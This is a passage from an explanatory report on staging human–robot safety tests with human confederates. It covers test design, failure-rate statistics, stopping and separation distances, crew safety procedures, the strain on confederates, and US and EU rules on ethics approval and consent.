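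In *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction*, Innes and Morrison (2020) examined 100 influential studies of people's reactions to robots. They looked for "demand characteristics", cues that tell people how the researcher hopes they will behave, and for effects of the experimenter's own expectations. They often found several such problems, and warn that laboratory findings may not apply elsewhere as a result. Automating the experiment does not solve this. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), people gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted about a virtual reality illusion, even when they had not experienced the illusion.

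This criticism applies strongly to ratings and much less to physical measurements. A walker who has heard that the robot will give way may report that it did, but that expectation doesn't affect how a sensor measures the distance between them.

### Instructions, cues and checks

The simplest remedy is to give instructions that leave little to interpretation. *Human-centered Benchmarking for Socially-compliant Robot Navigation* (2022) recommends telling people to walk three metres forward in a straight line rather than to walk around the room for ten seconds.

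It also helps to start walkers on a cue instead of at a set time. Pirk and colleagues told walkers to set off when the robot reached a certain point. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a crossing and normally travels at 1 metre per second, and a walker needs four seconds to reach the crossing. If the walker sets off six seconds after the robot, they meet. If the robot travels at only 0.8 metres per second, it is still 2 metres away when the walker arrives. If the walker instead sets off when the robot passes a mark 4 metres from the crossing, the slower robot is only 0.8 metres away when the walker arrives. The cue removes most of the error, and a signal based on the robot's speed as well as its position could remove more.

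Some behaviour is hard to fake on request. Kuhlen and Brennan point to studies in which researchers made listeners inattentive by secretly giving them a second task, instead of asking a confederate to look bored. A robotics tester who wants a distracted pedestrian could have the walker answer real messages on a phone.

Using several confederates keeps the result from depending on one person's habits. They should not know the hypothesis or which version of the software is running, and each should do few enough runs that they don't learn the robot's routine. The tester should also report how often each confederate took part and what training they had.

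The tester then needs a record of whether people followed the script. Video or floor sensors can show when the walker started, how fast they went and how far they strayed from the planned path. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* suggests written criteria for rejecting a run. For example, a run at an intersection might count only if the robot passes within two metres of the person, on a path that could cross theirs.

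Such criteria can remove the most important runs. If the robot lunges and the walker jumps off the line, the walker has broken the script because the robot did something dangerous. Testers should therefore reject a run based only on what the walker did before the robot could affect them, and should report how many runs they rejected and why.

### Different bodies, ages and walking aids

Fall detection also shows that a system tuned on confederates who are all alike can work less well for other people. According to *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection*, developers of these systems usually tested them with one to eight young, healthy adults who fell onto a pad. In *SisFall*, researchers set the detection thresholds of wearable sensors using young adults. When they applied those thresholds to elderly people, every measure they tried detected a smaller share of its target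 events.

A tester should vary the confederates' height, build, clothing and age, and include people who use canes, walking frames and wheelchairs. A fit 25-year-old in a borrowed wheelchair may look right to the camera but steer like a beginner. People who use a wheelchair every day would be better confederates for ordinary encounters, with surrogates for the dangerous ones.

The script can also vary how the confederate behaves. The guidelines for social robots propose a "human behavior playbook", in which some travellers in a station are in a hurry and others are not. The tester can pick a variation at random before each run, so that the choice doesn't depend on the robot's developers or the confederate's mood.

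### Repeatability and natural behaviour

These controls can make an encounter less realistic. *SocNavBench* (2021) warns that contrived scenes can make people behave in unnatural and constrained ways, and Pirk and colleagues acknowledge that people acting out an encounter may teeter in a way that passers-by would not. Under the guidelines, an instruction should be clear enough to carry out but loose enough to allow the range of behaviour that people show in real life. If a walker stops to answer the phone, a field researcher should record the event as part of the encounter, while a laboratory researcher comparing two controllers may have good reason to discard the run.

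The linguist Kerstin Fischer objects to holding the whole field to the laboratory standard in *Effect confirmed, patient dead* (2020). Her paper responds to Hoffman and Zhao's primer, whose example study has 64 participants per condition, roughly the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Fischer points out that many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees and that school classes usually have 20 to 30 pupils, so the requirement nearly rules out field studies. Laboratories can find 64 volunteers, but these tend to be people who like new technology, know that they are safe and have nothing else to do. Experiments that vary one signal at a time also miss how people and robots adjust to each other.

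The title refers to a drug that works in a laboratory dish but fails in the body. Similarly, a robot's signal may affect people reliably in the laboratory but differently in a busy care home.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Hoffman and Zhao say that their recommendations are neither absolute nor exhaustive, and that researchers have underused qualitative methods. Fischer does not oppose control, and her *Robots as Confederates* (2016) argues that robots make the best confederates for some studies of people.

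Most of the field was far from the standard she criticises. In *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues reviewed 101 papers from the main human–robot interaction conference between 2013 and 2015. Most experimental conditions had fewer than 20 participants, and about 75% of the studies took place in a laboratory.

For a safety tester, Fischer's objection is right about finding faults but much weaker about measuring how often they occur. A few visits to a care home can reveal that residents grab the robot for support, which no scenario had included. But those visits cannot show that the robot lets someone fall less than once in a hundred grabs. To show that, the tester has to stage the grab and repeat it.

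Repeating the scene with the same crew in the same room is also not enough. Gunes, Broz and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish repeating a study exactly, replicating it with a small change such as a new research team, and reproducing it with larger changes. They describe a team that tried *Ghost Driver*'s hidden-driver method in Europe. The method worked there too, but people who saw the car online were less likely than those who met it in person to believe it was driving itself.

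### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a robot meets a confederate 20 times and never fails. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
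|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. After 20 trials without a failure it is 13.9%, because a robot that failed at that rate would still get through all 20 one time in 20. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is no higher than 1%, a tester needs 299 trials if there are no failures, 473 if there is one, or 628 if there are two. The tester must choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad robot by luck. Some methods allow early stopping, but they adjust the calculation to account for it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that compares two robot controllers with up to 32% fewer trials.

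Comparisons between machines also need more trials than many researchers run. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each controller. With ten trials per task, *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), even with 20 trials of each controller and an 18-point gap between their scores, the lower-scoring controller has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

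### Why 300 trials can count as 43

All these figures assume that one trial gives no information about the next. Repeated trials with the same person break that assumption because the person's height, walk and clothes stay the same. If the robot detects that person easily once, it will probably do so again.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a robot always fails with wheelchair users, who make up one in ten of the people it will meet, and never fails with anyone else. A tester who picks five people at random has a 59% chance of picking no wheelchair users (0.9⁵). If that happens, the robot will pass every trial, no matter how many trials each person does.

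Survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results with the same person are. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results with different people, and 1 if all trials with the same person end the same way. The effective number of trials is the total number divided by the design effect.

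If five people have 60 trials each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 300 trials give about as much information as 43 independent ones. The table shows other test arrangements with the same ρ and no failures.

| People | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
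| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 600 | 3,000 | 49 | 5.9% |

The last row shows that extra runs with the same five people soon stop helping. However many runs they do, the effective number cannot exceed 5/0.1, or 50. Recruiting 25 more people helps far more than running ten times as many trials.

By the same calculation, the 90 frontal approaches one person made for Pirk and colleagues are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Their conclusion that batches of up to 30 runs are enough is reasonable for testing whether a software change affects the robot's behaviour with that walker, but it does not hold for the public who will use the corridor.

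The design effect is an approximation. It assumes that every pair of trials with the same person is equally alike, and it was derived for averages, so using it with the zero-failure formula adds another approximation. The tester also has to guess ρ, because a test without failures gives no information about how failures cluster. Gemini recognised 49% to 83% of the acted falls, depending on the performer, which suggests a ρ of roughly 0.07. Six performers are too few for a precise estimate, and another machine could give a very different value.

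Trials may share conditions as well as people. Runs on the same day may have the same light, floor and camera calibration, and a robot that works continuously may start a job with a mess left over from the last one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or allowing for the links between jobs. It adds that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. *LEAF* (2026) tested robot-controlling AI agents on three versions of each of 40 tasks, and grouped the 120 results by task when comparing models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

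### From staged failure rates to real ones

A tester usually stages difficult scenes far more often than they occur, so the overall failure rate in a test says little about the rate in use. Consider a delivery robot that faces three scenes equally often in a test (the figures are invented):

| What the person does | Failure rate | Share of test trials | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
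| Walks past | 0.1% | One third | 97% |
| Stops suddenly | 2% | One third | 2.9% |
| Steps backwards out of a doorway | 20% | One third | 0.1% |

The robot fails in 7.4% of test trials. To estimate the real rate, the tester multiplies the failure rate for each type of encounter by that type's share of real encounters and adds the results, which gives 0.097% + 0.058% + 0.02%, or about 0.18%. The test figure is about 40 times too high as a forecast, but it still shows that the doorway needs work.

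*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) avoids the problem by defining performance as an average over the environments the robot will meet and drawing the test trials from them. A tester who chooses scenes by hand has to weight them another way, for example by using the same written scenario to label encounters in recordings from the building and counting how often each type occurs.

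Even perfect weights would not make up for too few ordinary trials. More than half of the real failures in this example happen when somebody walks past the robot. Showing that the robot fails in no more than 0.1% of those encounters takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. After 30 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for this scene alone is 9.5%, over 50 times the estimated rate for all encounters together.

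Weighting also assumes that a scene has the same failure rate in a test as in real life, and it cannot account for scenes that the testers never staged. Junca and Junca tried two conventional fall detectors that each gave a false alarm on two of 182 laboratory clips (1.1%). In an occupied bedroom, with a different thermal camera, the detectors gave false alarms on 45 and 76 of 395 clips from ordinary living, or about 14 and 24 a day. The laboratory clips showed people standing, walking, resting and getting up off the floor. In the bedroom, people also worked at a desk, talked and handled the equipment.

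## How are the people in the test kept safe?

Running hundreds of trials gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but it also exposes people to the risk of injury hundreds of times. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring the confederate, the chance of at least one injury in 300 runs is about 3%. Every run must therefore meet the condition for using a person instead of a dummy, which is that the person would be safe even if the machine did nothing.

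### Waymo's procedure on the track

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo prepares its track crews. For example, if a test has a confederate step out from behind a parked van, the test coordinator uses the written request to decide who drives, who rides along as co-driver and who plays the pedestrian. A second coordinator checks that the plan follows company policy, and may also notice a speed or distance that the first one got wrong.

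After the briefing, the team does dry runs in which only one person or vehicle moves at a time. For example, the car drives past the van while the confederate stands well away from the road, and then the confederate walks the route while the car stays parked. If someone has misunderstood where to start, the team finds out before the car and the confederate move at the same time.

The crew also uses the dry runs to mark the ground. One mark shows the last point at which the car can start braking and still stop in time. The stopping distance runs from there to the "do-not-cross line", and the confederate has to stay out of that stretch. Everybody also practises leaving the scene, because without an agreed exit, a confederate and a swerving driver could both head for the same gap.

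Waymo trains people for each role in the classroom and on the track, and repeats the training periodically.

### Tracing an accident back to an instruction

Waymo developed this procedure with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. STPA looks for accidents that start with a wrong or badly timed instruction, as well as those that start with a broken part. The analyst lists the outcomes to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls whom. The analyst then asks whether each instruction in the diagram would be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, given too early or too late, or ended at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each error and how to prevent it. Waymo did this for every crew member at the start of a test, during it and at the end.

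In the scene with the van, one such instruction is the coordinator's radio call telling the confederate to go. (This example is an illustration and does not come from Waymo.)

| Error | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The coordinator doesn't make the call | The confederate guesses the moment and steps out |
| The coordinator makes it in the wrong situation | The confederate steps out while the safety operator is still adjusting the controls |
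| The coordinator makes it too late | The confederate steps out after the car has passed the last braking point |
| The coordinator releases the radio button too soon | The confederate hears "go" but misses the rest of "go on the next run" |

A late call is the most dangerous of these. A car at 25 mph covers 11 metres a second, so if the coordinator looks down for one second, the car can cover most of the distance it needs to stop, even if the radio, brakes and software all work perfectly.

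The crew therefore needs a rule that the confederate must not start once the car has passed the mark. They could enforce it with a green light that goes out when the car crosses the mark, and tell the confederate to move only while the light is on. If the bulb fails, the confederate stays behind the van and the crew loses one run. A red warning light would be worse, because the confederate could mistake a failed bulb for permission to go.

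STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and it covers only the errors that the analysts think of. Kusano and colleagues write that the test procedure contains sufficient mitigations for all of the unsafe actions, but the analysts may have missed some.

### How much room a car needs

The earlier stopping calculation for the parked van can be written as a formula:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

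Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. If the software takes half a second to react, a car moving at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels another 10.4 metres before it stops, or 16 metres in all.

A crew that marked out only 16 metres for the car to stop would be relying on the software it was testing. If the software fails, the safety operator has to brake and may need 1.5 seconds to do so. The car travels 16.8 metres in that time and needs about 27 metres in total to stop. With only 16 metres, it would hit the confederate at full speed just before the brakes took effect.

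| Speed | Braking | Software reacts in 0.5 s | Operator reacts in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m/s² | 16 m | 27 m |
| 25 mph, wetter road | 4 m/s² | 21 m | 32 m |
| 35 mph | 6 m/s² | 28 m | 44 m |

Even 27 metres may be too little, because an operator who wants to test the software fairly will wait to see whether it brakes. Waiting half a second adds 5.6 metres, for a total of about 33. A mark on the ground helps because the operator can decide in advance to brake if the car reaches it without slowing, which is easier than judging in the moment whether the car should already be braking.

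If the scene only works with a smaller gap, the crew should use a dummy.

### How much room a robot arm needs

The same reasoning applies to robot arms, except that the person may be moving towards the machine. ISO's specification for collaborative robots gives a formula for the "protective separation distance", the gap at which the robot must begin to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as follows:

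S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies it to a small industrial arm, the UR5, that works at the same table as a person's hands. The arm moves at up to 0.3 metres per second, takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop. The researchers assumed the person approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second.

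| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 |
| C | How far a hand can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | | 0.080 |
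| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | | 0.020 |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | | 0.020 |
| S_p | Total | | 0.35 |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total, so the result depends heavily on the assumed speed. The researchers assume 0.8 metres per second, which is slow for a hand, though they call their result conservative. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors, uses 2 metres per second for a reaching hand and 1.6 for a walking body (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). At 2 metres per second, the distance for the UR5 rises from 0.35 to 0.63 metres.

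Himmelsbach and colleagues also consider a larger and faster case, in which an arm moves at 2.5 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6. They calculate a separation distance of 2.92 metres, without the allowances for reach and measurement error. The distance rises to 3.82 metres if the person approaches at 2.5 metres per second. A tester who asks a confederate to snatch something from a robot or run up to it therefore has to recalculate the distance, because the factory's figure probably assumes a walking person.

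A robot cell usually applies the formula through two zones. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors both. The robot runs at normal speed until somebody enters the outer zone, slows in proportion as they come closer, and stops when they reach the inner zone. If the inner boundary is 1 metre from the robot and the outer one is 3 metres away, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

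A scanner that slows the robot when someone approaches protects the confederate but can spoil the measurement. If a robot run by a vision-language-action model slows down, the scanner may have caused it while the model did not respond to the person at all. The tester should log the model's commands separately from the scanner's. Testing the model at closer range requires a dummy or an artificial hand, with the scanner switched off and everyone outside the cell.

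The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for makers of industrial robots, excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). A tester can still use the formula for a household robot in a mock kitchen, but its assumptions come from factories, where people are adults with some training. If the arm reaches somebody despite the gap, the force limits for collaborative robots are the next safeguard.

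### When stopping a robot makes it fall

Most machines become safe when somebody cuts the power. A robot arm, for example, brakes and stays where it is. But a walking humanoid needs power and working software to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with certified safety equipment, including a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. When somebody breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, the safety controller sends the robot a wireless signal to stand still. Engineers can calculate how often the equipment will fail to send this signal. They have no such figure for the robot's balancing software, which then has to stop the robot and keep it standing.

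A sudden halt can tip such a robot over, so if it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step before stopping. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. They interrupted the wireless link 12 times, in four ways. The robot came to a stable stand every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, so the slowest stop exceeded their worst case. By the formula for trials without a failure, twelve successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

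A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds, and the robot may also be walking towards them. The whole workspace measured only 3 metres by 1.5. A falling robot can hit somebody about its own height away, so the crew should add that height to the stopping distance.

The G1 in this cell also had a laser sensor that stopped it in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this feature out of their safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was. Testers of other machines should also leave out safeguards whose reliability is unknown, and should never count the behaviour they are measuring as protection for the confederate.

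A robot might avoid some bad stops if it could predict when stopping would be dangerous. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it away. They simulated an emergency stop from many moments in the recordings, and about 35% of these stops ended in a fall or a collision. The stopping routine used no information about the surroundings, and in the simulated runs the usual problem was the upper body hitting something while the legs stood still.

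A neural network trained to predict dangerous moments recognised 94.1% of them in five new recordings of the real robot, but it also raised false alarms in 30% of the safe moments. In simulation, a stricter setting caught over 99% of dangerous moments and raised false alarms in 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability. That is doubtful, because SIL 2 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour, which a percentage of correct predictions does not measure. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, write that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence that certification requires.

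Laboratories often have someone hold a tether attached to the robot. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 papers that mention "robot wranglers", the people who set up, watch over and rescue robots. Twelve of the papers describe wranglers as protecting the robot or the people around it, but only ten describe them as trained. Tethers were first used to protect expensive equipment, and the person holding one stands close enough for the robot to fall on them. When a confederate has to be close to the robot, hanging the robot from an overhead frame that can take its full weight is safer, although this limits where it can walk.

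Standards offer little help so far. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 humanoids were due to ship in 2026, while international safety standards for them were still in development. Le Fil Robotique (2026), in an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reports that ISO had not yet published any of five texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots when the guide was written. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will nevertheless apply from 20 January 2027.

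China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a stroll, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Many of the other figures concern ability, such as picking up rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time. The speed limit helps, but people still need to keep their distance, because a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second close a gap of 2.3 metres in 1.1 seconds.

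### Tests without a procedure

In May 2015 a car dealer drove a Volvo XC60 at a group of onlookers to show that it would stop by itself. *This car safety demo went terribly wrong* (Davidson, 2015) describes a video in which the car rolls slowly backwards, pauses and then accelerates into two people, who were bruised but not seriously hurt.

The dealer was demonstrating City Safety, a system that helps to prevent low-speed collisions with the vehicle ahead. Detecting pedestrians required a $3,000 option from Volvo, which this car didn't have. A company spokesman added that the driver would have overridden the system anyway by pressing the accelerator. He said Volvo strongly recommends never testing towards real people, "only dummies or similar objects".

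Either of the demonstration's two faults would have been enough to cause the collision. A written request would probably have exposed the first, because somebody would have had to name the function being tested and confirm that the car had it. One run at a dummy would have shown that something was wrong without hurting anyone. The onlookers had no way to know this and trusted the dealer.

In August 2022, a campaign group released an advertisement in which a Tesla running the company's driver-assistance software hit child-sized mannequins. Several Tesla owners disputed the result and filmed their cars driving towards real children, in some cases their own, to show that the cars would stop. YouTube removed such videos, and NHTSA warned that people who test vehicle technology themselves could put lives at risk.

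These drivers knew what their software was supposed to do, which the Volvo dealer apparently did not. But each of them was the tester, the safety operator and the parent, and wanted the car to pass. They also learned very little from these risky tests, because a car that stops three times out of three could still have a failure rate as high as 63%. The advertisement had at least used mannequins, and its critics could have responded by testing with more mannequins, filming the tests better and publishing a record of every run.

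### The strain of playing an unkind part

A staged scene can also harm people psychologically. The virtual school attack distressed some participants so much that they stopped taking part. The people who act out a scene can suffer too, especially if they have to be cruel or deceitful to someone who doesn't know it is an act.

Robotics researchers have noticed that some hidden operators in their own laboratories find the work upsetting. In some experiments on awkward or hostile robots, the operator has to argue with participants, provoke them or lie to them through the robot. Ethics reviews usually consider risks to participants but not to researchers. The operators are often students, who may find it hard to complain to the professor who designed the study.

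Repetition probably makes it worse. The two undergraduates who shared the confederate's role in the card-sorting experiment performed the dishonest act for 41 students, or about 20 times each if they split the sessions equally.

The most important protection is a confederate's right to refuse a role or a single run without giving a reason, and without losing pay or a good reference. Refusing is harder for employees, like Waymo's, and for students. It helps if they can tell somebody other than their manager or supervisor, and if the tester has a replacement ready so that a refusal doesn't cancel the session. During a run, anyone present should be able to stop it with one agreed word. The crew should treat every halt as correct, even an unnecessary one, or people will hesitate the next time.

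Rotating people between roles limits how long anyone spends in an unpleasant or dangerous one. On a track, it also helps prevent overconfidence. Someone who has stepped in front of the same car 50 times and seen it stop every time will begin to trust it and may stand closer. The tester should set the limit before the session starts, because people who are tired or overconfident are bad at judging when to stop.

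After the session, the tester should debrief the confederates as well as the participants. If a confederate has insulted or deceived someone, the two can meet so that the participant learns the behavior was scripted and the confederate can drop the role. Researchers sometimes wait until the whole study is over to tell participants the truth, so that future participants don't hear about the deception. The confederate may then go on feeling guilty for weeks, and the tester should check on them during that time.

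The debrief should also cover near misses. If anyone reports contact with a robot, as when one drove onto a walker's foot, the crew should find the cause before the next run.

Some unkind roles don't need a person. If the robot has to say something hurtful, researchers can record the line once or have software speak it, so nobody has to repeat the insult to 20 strangers.

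## Who must approve a staged test, and whose consent is needed?

In the United States, federal law requires an ethics board to approve a staged test only if the test is research, somebody in it is a "human subject", and a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates it. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) contains these rules, which researchers call the Common Rule.

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". An experiment comparing two ways for robots to yield would count, but a check on whether a new software version is fit for release usually would not, because the result concerns one product.

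A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. In most robot tests, whether someone is a subject depends on whether the researcher is obtaining information about them. A person who walks in front of a machine is not a subject if the researcher studies only the machine.

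### Four people who meet the same robot

Suppose a university team with a federal grant sends a robot down a corridor, where it meets four people:

| Person | Human subject? | Consent under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A paid confederate who walks at the robot | No, if the team studies only the robot | Not required |
| A volunteer who rates the robot's manners | Yes | Required |
| An employee of the robot's maker who is checking a new release | Usually not | Not required |
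| A passer-by | Only if the team studies their reaction | Required, unless the board waives it |

The volunteer's session may not need a full review. The rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions", in which an adult agrees beforehand to something brief, harmless and painless that is unlikely to offend or embarrass them. The data must consist of the person's answers or of audio and video recordings, and further privacy conditions apply. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that a board adds little protection when the risk is low and the person has agreed in advance. A test in which a slow robot passes at a distance could qualify, but not one in which the robot might knock the volunteer over. A study that measured the volunteer's heart rate could not qualify either, because heart rate is neither an answer nor an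 audio or video recording.

A confederate can become a research subject during a session. Humboldt State University's *Consent to Act as a Research Participant* is a form for research assistants who had role-played participants and were about to fill in a 20-minute survey about the experience. Under the Common Rule, they became subjects because of the survey, not the role-playing.

Passers-by are the most awkward case. Researchers may watch public behaviour under another exemption, but only if the study involves no other kind of intervention, and steering a robot head-on at someone probably counts as one. The board can still waive consent if the risk is minimal (no more than that of daily life or a routine examination), the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people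 afterwards, for example with a notice at the end of the corridor.

If the team keeps only the robot's braking data, the passer-by no longer counts as a subject under the rules, although the robot can still hit them. The approval criteria mention risks to subjects, while risks to "others" appear only later, in the duty to report unexpected problems. A careful board will ask about bystanders anyway, but it may need help to judge the answer. It must have at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, but none of them has to know how a robot brakes. The board may invite an expert to help, but the expert cannot vote.

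### The same scene at a university and at a company

A company that pays for its own test can stage the same corridor scene, ask volunteers the same questions and publish the answers without the ethics approval that the Common Rule requires. A journal may still ask for a review, and state law may add requirements. The Common Rule does apply if the company takes a federal research grant for the work. If the product is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and ethics review, whoever pays for the test.

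Workplace safety law covers the company's employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Act does not require anyone to approve a staged test beforehand, and an inspector may arrive only after an accident. An ethics board reviews the plan before anyone meets the robot, but it seldom visits the laboratory.

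An actor hired for one afternoon as an independent contractor can fall outside both systems, being neither a subject nor an employee. Their protection then depends mostly on the contract, which should cover medical costs and the right to stop. (Covert security tests depend on a contract too, but one that gives the testers authority to enter.)

### When researchers may deceive people

University boards distinguish deception, which involves telling participants something false, from incomplete disclosure, such as not mentioning that the robot runs one of two programs. Introducing a confederate as a fellow volunteer is deception, and UCSB's *ORahs Definitions* lists such a confederate among its examples.

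The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) sets conditions that are typical of university policies:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Its likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception.
- No honest method would work.
- The deception does not concern anything that would affect a person's willingness to take part.

The last condition is the strictest for robot tests. Many people would want to know that the robot drove onto somebody's foot last month, so a researcher cannot hide that to get a natural reaction. The smoke-filled hallway described earlier is a hard case, because some volunteers would surely have stayed away if they had known about the false emergency.

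Researchers can ask participants to agree to being deceived. The exemption for benign interventions covers deception only if participants know in advance that the researcher will mislead them or leave them unaware of the study's nature or purpose. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* offers the wording "We cannot tell you every detail of this study ahead of time", with a promise of a full explanation later. Participants who have read this will be looking for a trick, which may spoil a study of trust but won't harm a study of the robot's braking.

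In the debriefing, the researcher should tell the person what was false and why, and let them react. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for watching for distress and responding to it. The person should also be able to withdraw their data, and Texas A&M University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2024) does not allow deception without that option.

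If someone asks to withdraw their data after engineers have trained a model on the day's video, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model. The team should therefore keep recordings out of training until everyone in them has been debriefed and had time to object.

### Why the review can miss the actor

The Common Rule's criteria concern a study's subjects, not its confederates, so reviewers who follow them can approve a study that frightens or exhausts the confederate. The standard form therefore has no obvious place to report the strain of playing an unkind part.

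A board could close most of the gap by adding one page to its form where the team lists everyone in the room, what could happen to each of them, and who can stop the run. Boards are already slow and have no mandate to supervise staff, so a university could send the page to its safety office instead, as long as someone other than the study's designer reads it.

### Tests outside the laboratory in Europe

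Whether the European Union's AI Act applies to a staged test depends partly on where the test takes place. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). This exclusion does not cover real-world testing, which means temporary testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". It therefore covers a test in a laboratory's mock kitchen, though other European and national law still applies, but not a test in the kitchen of an occupied flat.

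Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* sets out the conditions for testing AI that the Act classes as high-risk. The developer submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't answer in time, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under ordinary liability law. Any ethics review that national law requires must still take place.

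Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*, the developer has to tell them:

- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part;
- that they may refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it;
- how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded;
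- the test's registration number and whom to contact.

The consent must be dated and documented, and the participant gets a copy. A participant who withdraws can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not undo what the developer has already done.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60's conditions to AI in products like toys and medical devices. They previously applied only to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing for another group of products, which includes cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery. Before allowing it, a state must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission.

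artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* shows what such a framework has to contain. The developer and the authority must agree on the plan, so silence is no longer enough. Consent, withdrawal, the time limit and liability carry over from Article 60. The condition that decisions be reversible does not, which makes sense for machines, since nobody can reverse a collision. But it leaves the authority to insist on whatever replaces it, such as a speed limit or a safety operator.

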